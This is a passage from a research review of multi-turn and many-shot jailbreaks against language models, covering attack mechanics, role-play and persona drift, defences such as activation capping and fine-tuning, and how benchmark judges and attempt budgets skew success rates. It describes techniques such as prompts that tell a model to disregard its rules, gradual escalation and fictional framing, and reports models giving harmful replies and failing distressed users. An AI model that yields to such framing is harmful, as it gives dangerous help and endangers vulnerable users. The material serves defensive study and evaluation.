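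Kim and colleagues found that, on the whole, an attack's success depended more on the prompt's length in tokens than on the number of harmful exchanges in it. They compared prompts that filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 exchanges. Harmless exchanges worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Repeated exchanges and meaningless text were also effective.

But these tests do not isolate the effect of length, because the prompts in the main experiments began by telling the model to disregard its rules. When an ordinary instruction replaced that one, the models resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler may therefore have mostly strengthened the opening instruction rather than acted as a jailbreak itself. As prompts grew longer, success also often peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum, a pattern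 that neither account predicts.

Other experiments show that the content of the examples matters. The attack failed when Anil and colleagues used the same number of examples but took them all from a single unrelated category. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, a study of defences, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B long prompts of harmful requests in which the invented assistant either complied or refused. Judges rated 54% to 71% of the model's replies to the final request as appropriate after prompts full of compliance from two of the datasets, and at least 99% after prompts full of refusals to the same kinds of request. Refusals are probably shorter than harmful answers, so the prompts may also have differed in length, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

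Safety training may account for some of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning and found that harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. In the finished model, harmless examples were more effective. Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. If that training taught the model to recognise a series of harmful exchanges, it would weaken the effect of harmful examples but not any effect of length. Current evidence suggests that both effects are real, and that their relative importance depends on the model and on what else the prompt contains.

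### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

The simplest defences add text to the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tried two of these against prompts with 205 harmful examples, using requests related to deception. Examples of refusals at the beginning reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while a written warning before and after the user's prompt reduced it to 2%. The researchers had not yet measured how such warnings affect ordinary use, and a model that constantly receives warnings about jailbreaks might become less helpful with legitimate long prompts.

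The position of the added text seems to matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues inserted a single refused request at different points in a many-shot prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the final request. This could explain why Anil and colleagues had little success with refusals at the beginning but much more with a warning that also appeared at the end.

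*Constitutional adapters* (2026) provides further evidence from four single-turn jailbreaks. A warning in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context) worked well when the context was short. It lost its effect as harmless padding made the context longer, and eventually the model did worse with the warning than without it. Defences that act directly on the activations at every token stayed effective at every length tested.

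Adding text at the end also has drawbacks, but Chen and colleagues found them to be small. Their added refusal raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama refused from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test, and the share that Qwen refused from 1.6% to 3.2% on another. Scores on tests of general ability fell slightly.

### Fine-tuning and input cleaning

Ackerman and Panickssery combined two defences. The first, input cleaning, strips the user's text of the special markers that separate turns. An attacker can still write an invented dialogue, but has to label the speakers with ordinary words. The second is fine-tuning, in which they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on a fairly small dataset of about 4,000 examples. These included ordinary conversations as well as many-shot prompts, some with imitation speaker labels, that were followed by an appropriate reply.

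They tested the result on three sets of harmful requests and one set in which the invented assistant insults the user, with up to 48 examples per prompt. Two other language models judged the replies. Fine-tuning alone raised the share of appropriate replies to harmful requests from 54–79%, depending on the dataset, to 96–99%. In the insult tests, it raised the share from 3–4% to at least 97%. Input cleaning alone worked almost perfectly on the harmful requests but left most replies in the insult tests inappropriate. With both defences, at least 97% of replies were appropriate on every dataset.

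Unlike Anil and colleagues, Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning flattened the curve. On three of the four datasets, extra examples no longer made the undesired reply more likely. They attribute this to the imitation labels in the training data. Another possible reason is that they trained on prompts as long as the test prompts, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30.

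The curve still sloped on the fourth dataset, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the tuned model would start to give harmful answers at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this as out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model with 128,000 tokens. So the defence may also have only delayed the attack on that dataset.

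Anil and colleagues feared that a defence like this would weaken ordinary in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery found no such loss in their one test of it, in which the model had to work out a rule about odd and even numbers from up to 64 examples. The tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. It did worse in long, friendly conversations. Judges comparing replies side by side preferred the original model 52% to 59% of the time and the tuned model 18% to 23%, apparently because the tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges saw replies one at a time, they rated nearly all of them from both models as appropriate, except in the more varied real-world chats, where the tuned model scored slightly but not significantly lower. A test of one small model on one artificial task is not enough to show that the defence preserves in-context learning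 in general.

### Newer models

Chen and colleagues also report success rates for larger commercial models. The figures below are for many-shot prompts on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Model | No added defence | With a refusal after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

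The paper is inconsistent about how many examples these prompts contained. In one place it gives the Llama and Qwen figures as results with 32 examples, and in another with 64 and 256. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, it reports rates of 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 examples.

Many-shot prompts thus worked much less often on the commercial models than on the small open ones. This does not contradict the earlier finding that larger models learn faster from examples, because the companies had two years to respond to the attack. Filters around the models may also have lowered the success rate. Kim and colleagues left most commercial models out of their study because built-in filters would have hidden how the models themselves behave.

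The same commercial models were far more vulnerable to gradual escalation. In the same tests, Crescendo succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are no longer current, so the rates for the newest ones could be quite different.

### When a content classifier can catch the attack

A classifier that reads the whole prompt should detect a many-shot jailbreak more easily than gradual escalation, because the prompt contains many examples of forbidden content and usually ends with an openly harmful request. Anthropic reported more success with classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model than with training the model to refuse. The repeated pattern of user and assistant labels is another possible sign, although Anil and colleagues found that changing the labels did not stop the attack and sometimes made it more effective.

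The classifier may find less evidence of an attack if the examples fall outside the subjects it covers. One that looks only for biological or cybersecurity threats might not flag a long series of insults or answers about fraud. Examples from other categories can still influence the model, so the final request could be the only part that the classifier recognises. Harmless filler of the kind Kim and colleagues used creates the same difficulty, though an instruction to disregard the rules may also reveal the attack.

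If the invented exchanges are sent as earlier turns, a check that reads only the newest message will miss them. It still reads the final request, which is openly harmful in a typical many-shot jailbreak, so it is more likely to catch this attack than one that ends with the last message of a Crescendo conversation. Even a classifier that reads the whole prompt can fail, because some detectors become unreliable on very long inputs.

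## Role-play and the drift of the assistant's character

In some jailbreaks, the user sets up a story or assigns the model a role, and the model's character answers a request that the assistant would have refused. A model can also drift from its usual character over a long conversation without being assigned another one, sometimes when nobody is attempting a jailbreak.

### Why a model can take on characters

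A language model first learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people. To do that well, it has to track what each person knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A version of Claude without assistant training continued the story by having him write a lukewarm reference.

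On their account, the training that turns such a model into a chatbot refines one character, which they call the Assistant and whose traits include refusing harmful requests. The other characters remain available, and the text of a conversation can bring them back. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. Many characters fit the opening lines, and each further line narrows the range.

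A fictional frame therefore changes what counts as a fitting reply. If someone asks the Assistant for a forged passport, a refusal fits. If someone in a crime novel asks a forger for one, a refusal would be odd. As a simplification, let *a* be the probability that the model continues as the Assistant, and suppose that it otherwise continues as some more compliant character. Then

P(refusal) = *a* · P(refusal | Assistant) + (1 − *a*) · P(refusal | other character).

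If the Assistant refuses a request 98% of the time and the other character refuses it 10% of the time (both rates are invented), the model refuses that same request 94% of the time when *a* is 0.95 and 45% of the time when *a* is 0.4. Real models don't separate the two characters this cleanly, because they can play a part while still describing themselves as an AI and keeping the Assistant's limits.

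*Many Are My Names* (2026) offers some evidence of this mixture inside models. It examined a set of features, which are patterns in the activations that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Nearly all of them were almost inactive when the model wrote as the Assistant. On average, about 19% of a feature's activity occurred in role-play and 76% in stories, though this varied widely between features. Role-play may therefore rely partly on the same features that separate the Assistant from fiction.

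Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this account explains. Some jailbreaks are nearly meaningless strings of text, which are unlikely to suggest a more compliant character. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in the underlying model instead.

### Roles assigned in one message

A user can assign a role and make the harmful request in the same message. A per-request check then receives the whole attack, as it does with a many-shot jailbreak sent as one prompt, but it can still miss it. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each prompt separately and reports that the prompts it wrongly passed as safe included harmful requests inside elaborate stories.

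Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied this kind of attack in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests asked directly, but at most 10.4% of the same requests inside a role-play. For most of the models, the switch to role-play also removed a short system prompt, so role-play may not account for the whole drop in refusals.

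The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and compared the model's average activations for the two groups. They then measured how much of this difference remained in role-play, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. When role-play had overcome a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the reply. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The model still seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in role-play, but the distinction has less influence on how the reply begins. Editing the activations at those tokens brought refusals back, up to 100% of the time in selected settings, which shows that they affect whether the model refuses.

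A role that builds up over many turns is harder for a per-request check to catch, because the character's nature, the setting and the purpose of the scene may all come from earlier messages. The model's own character can also change gradually, without any message assigning a new one. To study this, researchers need a way to measure how far a model has moved from the Assistant character.

### The Assistant Axis

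In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed such a measure for three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies. A judge removed the replies where the model had not taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one list of numbers per role, and did the same for the model behaving normally.

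In all three models, the roles differed most along a similar direction, with evaluators and consultants near one end and characters such as bards and ghosts near the other. The normal Assistant was close to the extreme of the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

*v* = average activations as the Assistant − average activations in other roles.

A reply's position on the axis is the projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ of its activations *h* onto this direction, and a higher value means the model is closer to the Assistant. Pushing the activations toward the Assistant end made role-play jailbreaks less effective. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

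Part of the axis exists before assistant training. Lu and colleagues took two models trained only to predict text and pushed them toward the Assistant end of the axis, which made them describe themselves more often in supportive professional roles, such as therapist or consultant. The Assistant seems to draw on human characters that the model learned before assistant training.

### Which conversations move the model

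To see how the position changes over a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever of the three other models played the user.

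The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. The model may drift largely because the user's messages do. However, neighbouring messages tend to resemble each other, and the analysis did not separate the messages' effect from that of the model's previous position. The history could therefore matter more than these figures suggest.

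One case study shows that the effect of a role can fade during a conversation. The first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the model moved far from its Assistant character and answered unethical questions. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, which brought the model back into its normal range. It refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

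### Position and harmful replies

Distance from the Assistant only moderately predicts harmful replies. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions, and followed each with 440 different harmful requests. The model's position after the first exchange had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the second, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies were very rarely harmful when the model had stayed near the Assistant end. Farther away, the rate depended on the character. The demon gave more harmful replies than the angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

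Lu and colleagues then limited how far the model could move, a method they call activation capping. With *v* scaled to length 1 and τ as the lowest permitted position, the activations become

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

If the position is at or above τ, nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of *v* to bring it up to τ. For example, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *h* = (5, 0) and τ = 5, the position is 3, which is 2 too low. The formula therefore adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to *h*, which gives (6.2, 1.6). The new position is 0.6 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 5.

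On 1,100 role-play jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The uncapped models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these jailbreaks, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35%. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings using the same tests they report results on, so the reduction may look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

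The 60% figure comes from roles assigned in a single prompt. The evidence that capping works against drift over a conversation is a handful of case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages to a capped model. The capped replies were safer, but a real user would have answered them with different messages. None of the four ability tests measured fiction or role-play, where a limit on the model's character seems most likely to do damage. The three models were well behind the commercial systems of the time, and the study did not cover models that reason before they answer.

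### Instructions that lose their hold

Researchers had already noticed that instructions can weaken during a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might tell the chatbot to reply in French and the other to always be cheerful. At each of eight rounds, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the reply still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only infer from the messages.

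Li and colleagues propose attention decay as the cause of the drift. As a model generates each token, it distributes its attention over all the earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1. If attention were spread evenly, a system prompt of 100 tokens would get 10% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2.5% in one of 4,000. In a smaller Llama 2 model, however, attention to the system prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues found that the drift and the decline in attention occur together, and they present the causal link as a hypothesis.

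*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites several later studies in which models followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. Attention decay would most directly affect rules a developer writes into the system prompt. It is less obvious why attention decay would weaken refusals learned in training, since those do not depend on a particular passage in the context.

Models can also drift toward their default Assistant character. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek sarcastic or cold personalities and followed them for up to 100 turns. The sarcastic ones became less hostile and the cold ones became warmer, as both moved toward each model's default style. A long conversation can evidently weaken an assigned role as well as the default one, so a detector cannot infer the direction of drift from length alone.

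### Drift that nobody intends

Long working sessions can change a model's manner too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions in which people used AI agents, mostly for programming. They copied the context at various points and asked the model an unrelated question about itself, such as which programming language it likes best. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer kept to the usual assistant style. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of equal length.

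In the main comparison, which used a single long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the meaningless text. The change was often present at the first point measured and did not grow steadily. It usually persisted after compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a session with a summary to save space. A short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the normal style in nearly all the models tested, although control tests suggest that other interruptions might work as well.

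Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after much longer sessions than Lu and colleagues used, and they measured style. These differences may explain why their result seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding kept models close to the Assistant. A change in style, such as naming a favourite programming language, does not mean that a model has become willing to help with a weapon.

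The potential harm is clearer when users are in distress. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, as "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." It said, for example, that ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI made the statement in August 2025, as a couple's lawsuit over the death of their 16-year-old son drew wide attention, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI did not say how often such failures happened or what caused them.

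Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations with simulated users in distress. As the models moved away from the Assistant, they encouraged the users to withdraw from other people and failed to respond properly to signs of suicidal thinking. With capping, the models suggested contact with others instead. These results make a change of character a plausible cause in those cases, but they do not show that the same thing happened in ChatGPT.

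OpenAI has since reported improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenAI had trained its models to detect risk that emerges over a conversation. ChatGPT can also use short, temporary notes about serious warning signs from a user's earlier conversations.

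In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, these changes improved the rate of safe replies by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after the changes. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. The changes make the model pay more attention to what the user has revealed, whereas capping keeps the model's character from drifting.

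Safeguards in open models can still weaken badly when a user keeps repeating or rephrasing a harmful request. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. A classifier judged 85% to 100% of first replies safe. The share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply and between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first.

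Over the longer conversations, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, even as the model's replies got worse. The latest message therefore cannot fully explain the decline, and Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions make further ones more likely. They also caution that a user can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly through messages rated safe. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures include many conversations in which the safeguards had already failed. The study tested only two requests and used one classifier to judge the results, so the exact rates may not hold more widely.

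### Telling attacks from ordinary role-play

People use role-play to write fiction, practise job interviews, learn languages and play games, and most of it is legitimate. A detector that recognises role-play would flag all of these uses. If one role-play conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 of them would include 100 attacks. A detector that catches 90 of those attacks and flags 1% of the harmless conversations would raise 999 false alarms, about 11 for every attack it catches. OpenAI makes the same point about conversations involving a mental health crisis, which are also rare.

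Suppressing role-play inside the model has a similar drawback. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited the models' activations to counteract the fictional scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit made the models refuse more in general but did not restore their ability to refuse selectively.

The content of the reply is probably a better way to separate the two. A villain in a story can threaten to poison someone without giving a method that would work outside the story. A classifier could check whether the reply would still provide real help without the names and the plot. OpenAI's training on the safety of the answer and Anthropic's exchange classifier use a similar idea.

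Probing the model's activations might also help. In the activations at the request itself, the difference between harmful and harmless requests largely survived role-play, so a probe there could do better than one where the reply begins. But Chowdhury and colleagues compared averages over groups of requests, which does not show that a probe could classify individual ones. They also studied roles assigned in a single message, with the harmful request stated openly. After a long escalating conversation, the final request may contain nothing openly harmful, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the earlier turns can also make a harmful reply look benign to a probe.

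Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring a model in use by its position on the Assistant Axis. Because harmful replies were rare near the Assistant end, a service could run a content check that takes more compute only when the model moves far from that end. Most coding and writing help would then skip the second check, though many harmless stories would still trigger it. This would probably do little against gradual escalation, because the user often asks for explanations and practical advice, and such requests tended to keep the models close to the Assistant end.

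## How often multi-turn attacks succeed and what the figures measure

In 2024, most researchers tested their jailbreak defences with automated, single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced human testers attack such defences through a chat window, and the testers succeeded far more often than the automated attacks. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all the defences protected one small model from that year. But it is still difficult to tell how much of a reported success rate comes from the conversation and how much from the attacker's time, the number of attempts and the choice of judge.

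### Human testers against four defences

Li and colleagues tested four defences, all applied to Llama 3 8B, against 240 harmful goals from HarmBench. Up to three testers worked on each goal, each starting from scratch with 30 minutes to reach it. They could not see the model's internals or edit its replies. A success counted only if the tester, a second person and GPT-4o all agreed that the model had produced the harmful content. The researchers also ran six automated single-message attacks on the three open-source defences and counted a goal as reached if any of the six worked.

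| Defence | Human testers | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% |

The 0% for Cygnet, a closed model, comes from earlier tests by Zou and colleagues, which used a different setup. Except for DeRTa, the defences had looked strong against automated attacks, but human attackers got past them for between half and three quarters of the goals.

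The testers had two possible advantages over the automated attacks, because they were human and could send several messages. They used more than one turn in 91.6% of their successful attacks, but the study did not measure how well they would have done with only one. Li and colleagues suggest this as future work and warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison. They also point out that real attackers usually want a few harmful results rather than 240, and can spend much longer than 30 minutes on each.

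In a second experiment, testers attacked a model from which developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit. After 240 hours of work in total, the testers had succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined.

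Li and colleagues published the successful conversations as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, or MHJ. It contains 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages, an average of about five per conversation. It leaves out the model's replies and some of the most sensitive material. Other researchers now replay these messages against newer models. This measures how often the old messages work on a new model, but a person who could react to the new model's replies might succeed considerably more often.

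### The same attacks under different rules

*MT-JailBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, measures how much an attack's success rate depends on its budget and the judge. It tests five automated multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, on 159 goals from HarmBench. The attacks originally came with different judges and different rules for retrying and restarting. The researchers first ran each attack under its original rules, with up to 50 exchanges with the target model. They then gave all five the same smaller budget of at most 10 exchanges, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts.

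For each budget, they also counted successes in a stricter way. Two of their judges answer yes or no and the third scores harmfulness on a five-point scale, and a success counted only if all three agreed. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, all judges | Small budget, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
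| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Under the original rules, Chain of Attack was the most successful method and Crescendo the least. When the budget was small and all three judges had to agree, X-Teaming came first and Crescendo second, while Foot-in-the-Door dropped from second place to last. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points with the smaller budget but by 59 when all the judges had to agree, so its high original figure came mostly from a lenient judge. ActorBreaker's rate fell more from the smaller budget than from the stricter judging, because it could no longer start again with a different approach. Chain of Attack's rate fell a lot under both changes.

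Stricter counting also reduced the figures for older models, but they remained high. With the small budget and all three judges, the best attack succeeded for 67.3% of goals on GPT-4o, 63.5% on Llama 3 70B and 45.9% on Llama 3 8B. The best result on GPT-5, 25.2%, is 40 of the 159 goals. With that sample size, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so X-Teaming's lead over Crescendo may be due to chance. The GPT-5 results may reflect OpenAI's safety classifiers as well as the model.

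The strictest count, which requires all three judges to agree, removes many false successes but can also be too low. If each judge independently missed 10% of real successes, all three would recognise only 0.9³, or about 73%, of them.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, points out another problem with rescoring old conversations. An automated attack often uses its judge to decide when to stop. If a lenient judge accepts a weak answer at the third turn, the attack ends there, and a stricter judge later counts it as a failure. If the attack had used the stricter judge from the start, it would have continued and might have succeeded. Chain of Attack's drop from 81.1% to 20.8% therefore shows that its original judge accepted many answers that other judges rejected, but not how well the attack would do with a stricter judge guiding it.

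### How far judges disagree

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, found even larger disagreements. They built a set of 10,389 scripted conversations, each with two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They also ran older sets of conversations against newer models. GPT-4o-mini and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, judged the answers.

When the MHJ conversations were replayed against GPT-5, the success rate was 8.7% with Llama Guard as the judge and 42.2% with GPT-4o-mini. For CoSafe, another public set of multi-turn conversations, the rates were 0.6% and 51.9%. Depending on the judge, GPT-5 can appear to resist these conversations almost completely or to fail about half the time.

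Song and colleagues had people check a sample of answers from five other models to see which judge was more accurate, and the result varied by model. The GPT judge agreed with people on 91.3% of the answers from GPT-4.1-mini, but on only 13.4% of those from a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Llama Guard agreed with people more often on the DeepSeek model, but it also marked as harmful 60% of that model's answers that people considered harmless, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

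A difference in attack success rate between two models may come partly from a judge that misgrades one model's style of answer. Checking the judge against human ratings once doesn't solve this, because a judge that works well on one model can fail on another.

### More attempts

Multi-turn attacks often give the attacker many chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

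1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. The turns of a conversation are not independent attempts, but the calculation shows that allowing more attempts can greatly raise the success rate even if earlier turns don't make the model more likely to comply.

Song and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts by running the same scripts up to ten times. The user's messages didn't change, so only randomness in the model's replies could change the outcome. On the DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini judged that 26.6% of the scripts succeeded on the first attempt, 66.5% within five attempts and 77.9% within ten. On GPT-4.1-mini, the rate rose from 80.4% to 93.2%.

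A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly reports success on 5% of failed attempts, then over ten attempts it would report at least one success for about 40% of goals, even if the model never complies. High success rates after many attempts are therefore doubly uncertain unless someone checks the reported successes by hand.

Extra chances explain only part of the success of multi-turn attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* followed 945 attacks on agents built on Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini models for up to 15 rounds each. The share that had succeeded rose from 0.32% after the first round to 5.08% after five and 11.43% after all 15. If every round had been as likely to succeed as the first, the total would have reached only 4.7%. Later rounds were therefore more likely to succeed, perhaps because the history made the agents more compliant or because the attackers learned from their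 failures. An attacker may also use the first round mainly to prepare.

Crescendo's results in *MT-JailBench* also suggest that more than persistence is involved. When the budget shrank to ten exchanges, its success rates on the four models changed by at most 5 points, and rose slightly on three of them. Ten exchanges still give the attacker several chances, but Crescendo evidently does not need dozens.

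Studies still allow different attacks different numbers of attempts and turns. *TRACE* (2026) follows each attack's published procedure, allowing three conversations of up to ten turns each for Crescendo, three of up to seven for X-Teaming, and six attempts for an attack called ICON. This is reasonable for testing a defence against each attack as published, but if ICON succeeds more often than Crescendo, the extra attempts could be the reason.

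### Conversations compared with single messages

Song and colleagues also compared conversations with single messages that had the same harmful goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In five categories of harm where single messages had rarely worked, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

This comparison favours conversations. Song and colleagues kept a generated conversation in the dataset only if its average success rate across four open models and two judges was at least 75%. They describe no such filter for the single messages, which came from a different attack generator. Single messages that had passed the same test would also have scored well. The researchers also chose the categories behind the 44.8-point figure for their low single-message results. Some of those results were probably low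 by chance, so an increase was likely in any case.

A smaller experiment on 50 new harmful goals avoids the filter. Song and colleagues compared the original single-message requests with conversations that their trained generators wrote for the same goals:

| Target model | Single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
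| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations still succeeded more often than single requests, but only by 3 to 13 percentage points, and longer conversations were not consistently more successful than shorter ones. The individual rates are rough, since 8% of 50 goals is only four successes. The comparison may still favour conversations, because their messages came from a generator trained to write attacks and the single requests did not.

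However, scripted conversations may understate how effective a real conversation can be. The user's messages in *MultiBreak* are fixed in advance, whereas Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message in response to the model's last reply. Those were the top two attacks on all four models in *MT-JailBench* when the budget was small and all the judges had to agree. *MT-JailBench* attributes much of the difference between attacks to how they write their messages, and suggests that adapting to the replies may contribute.

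The *SoK* survey's comparison of repeated and escalating requests, described earlier, is still better evidence that the conversation itself matters. The gap on GPT-4o was 53 points, so escalation may have a substantial effect even if part of the gap comes from refusals that the repeated conversations probably contained.

Extra turns may also help only with certain kinds of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. In attacks that used forged receipts, 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts. In the other five categories combined, the counts were 18 of about 32,700 and 9 of about 34,500. Across all six categories, multi-turn attempts succeeded roughly 14 times as often as single-turn ones, but nearly all of the increase came from forged receipts. These tests concern payments by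 agents rather than harmful answers, but a combined figure could be misleading in the same way in any benchmark that includes different kinds of attack.

### What developers report about current models

Developers publish their own multi-turn results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In its multi-turn tests, policy experts write a description of a user, including the user's goals and tactics. Another Claude model then plays that user, and the tested model passes only if it responds appropriately throughout the conversation.

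The results below are pass rates, so higher is better. The API column shows results for the model without a system prompt, and the last column shows results for the consumer service claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Neither configuration included the probes and other monitoring that Anthropic uses in production.

| Risk area | Single messages, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
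|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Elections | 99.7% | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The single-message column counts replies that did not facilitate the requested harm, while the multi-turn column fails a whole conversation for one inappropriate reply. A model that replied appropriately 97% of the time, with independent errors, would complete ten replies without an error only 74% of the time. The multi-turn standard can also cover more than facilitating harm. In conversations about self-harm, Anthropic's experts objected to replies that described self-harm as a source of relief, even when the same replies discouraged it and directed the user to help. The 60% pass rate therefore does not mean that attackers succeeded 40% of the time.

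Even so, the experts found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Both weaknesses matter for gradual escalation. Anthropic says that these patterns were not widespread and that the claude.ai system prompt partly corrects them, but still lists maintaining a safety judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

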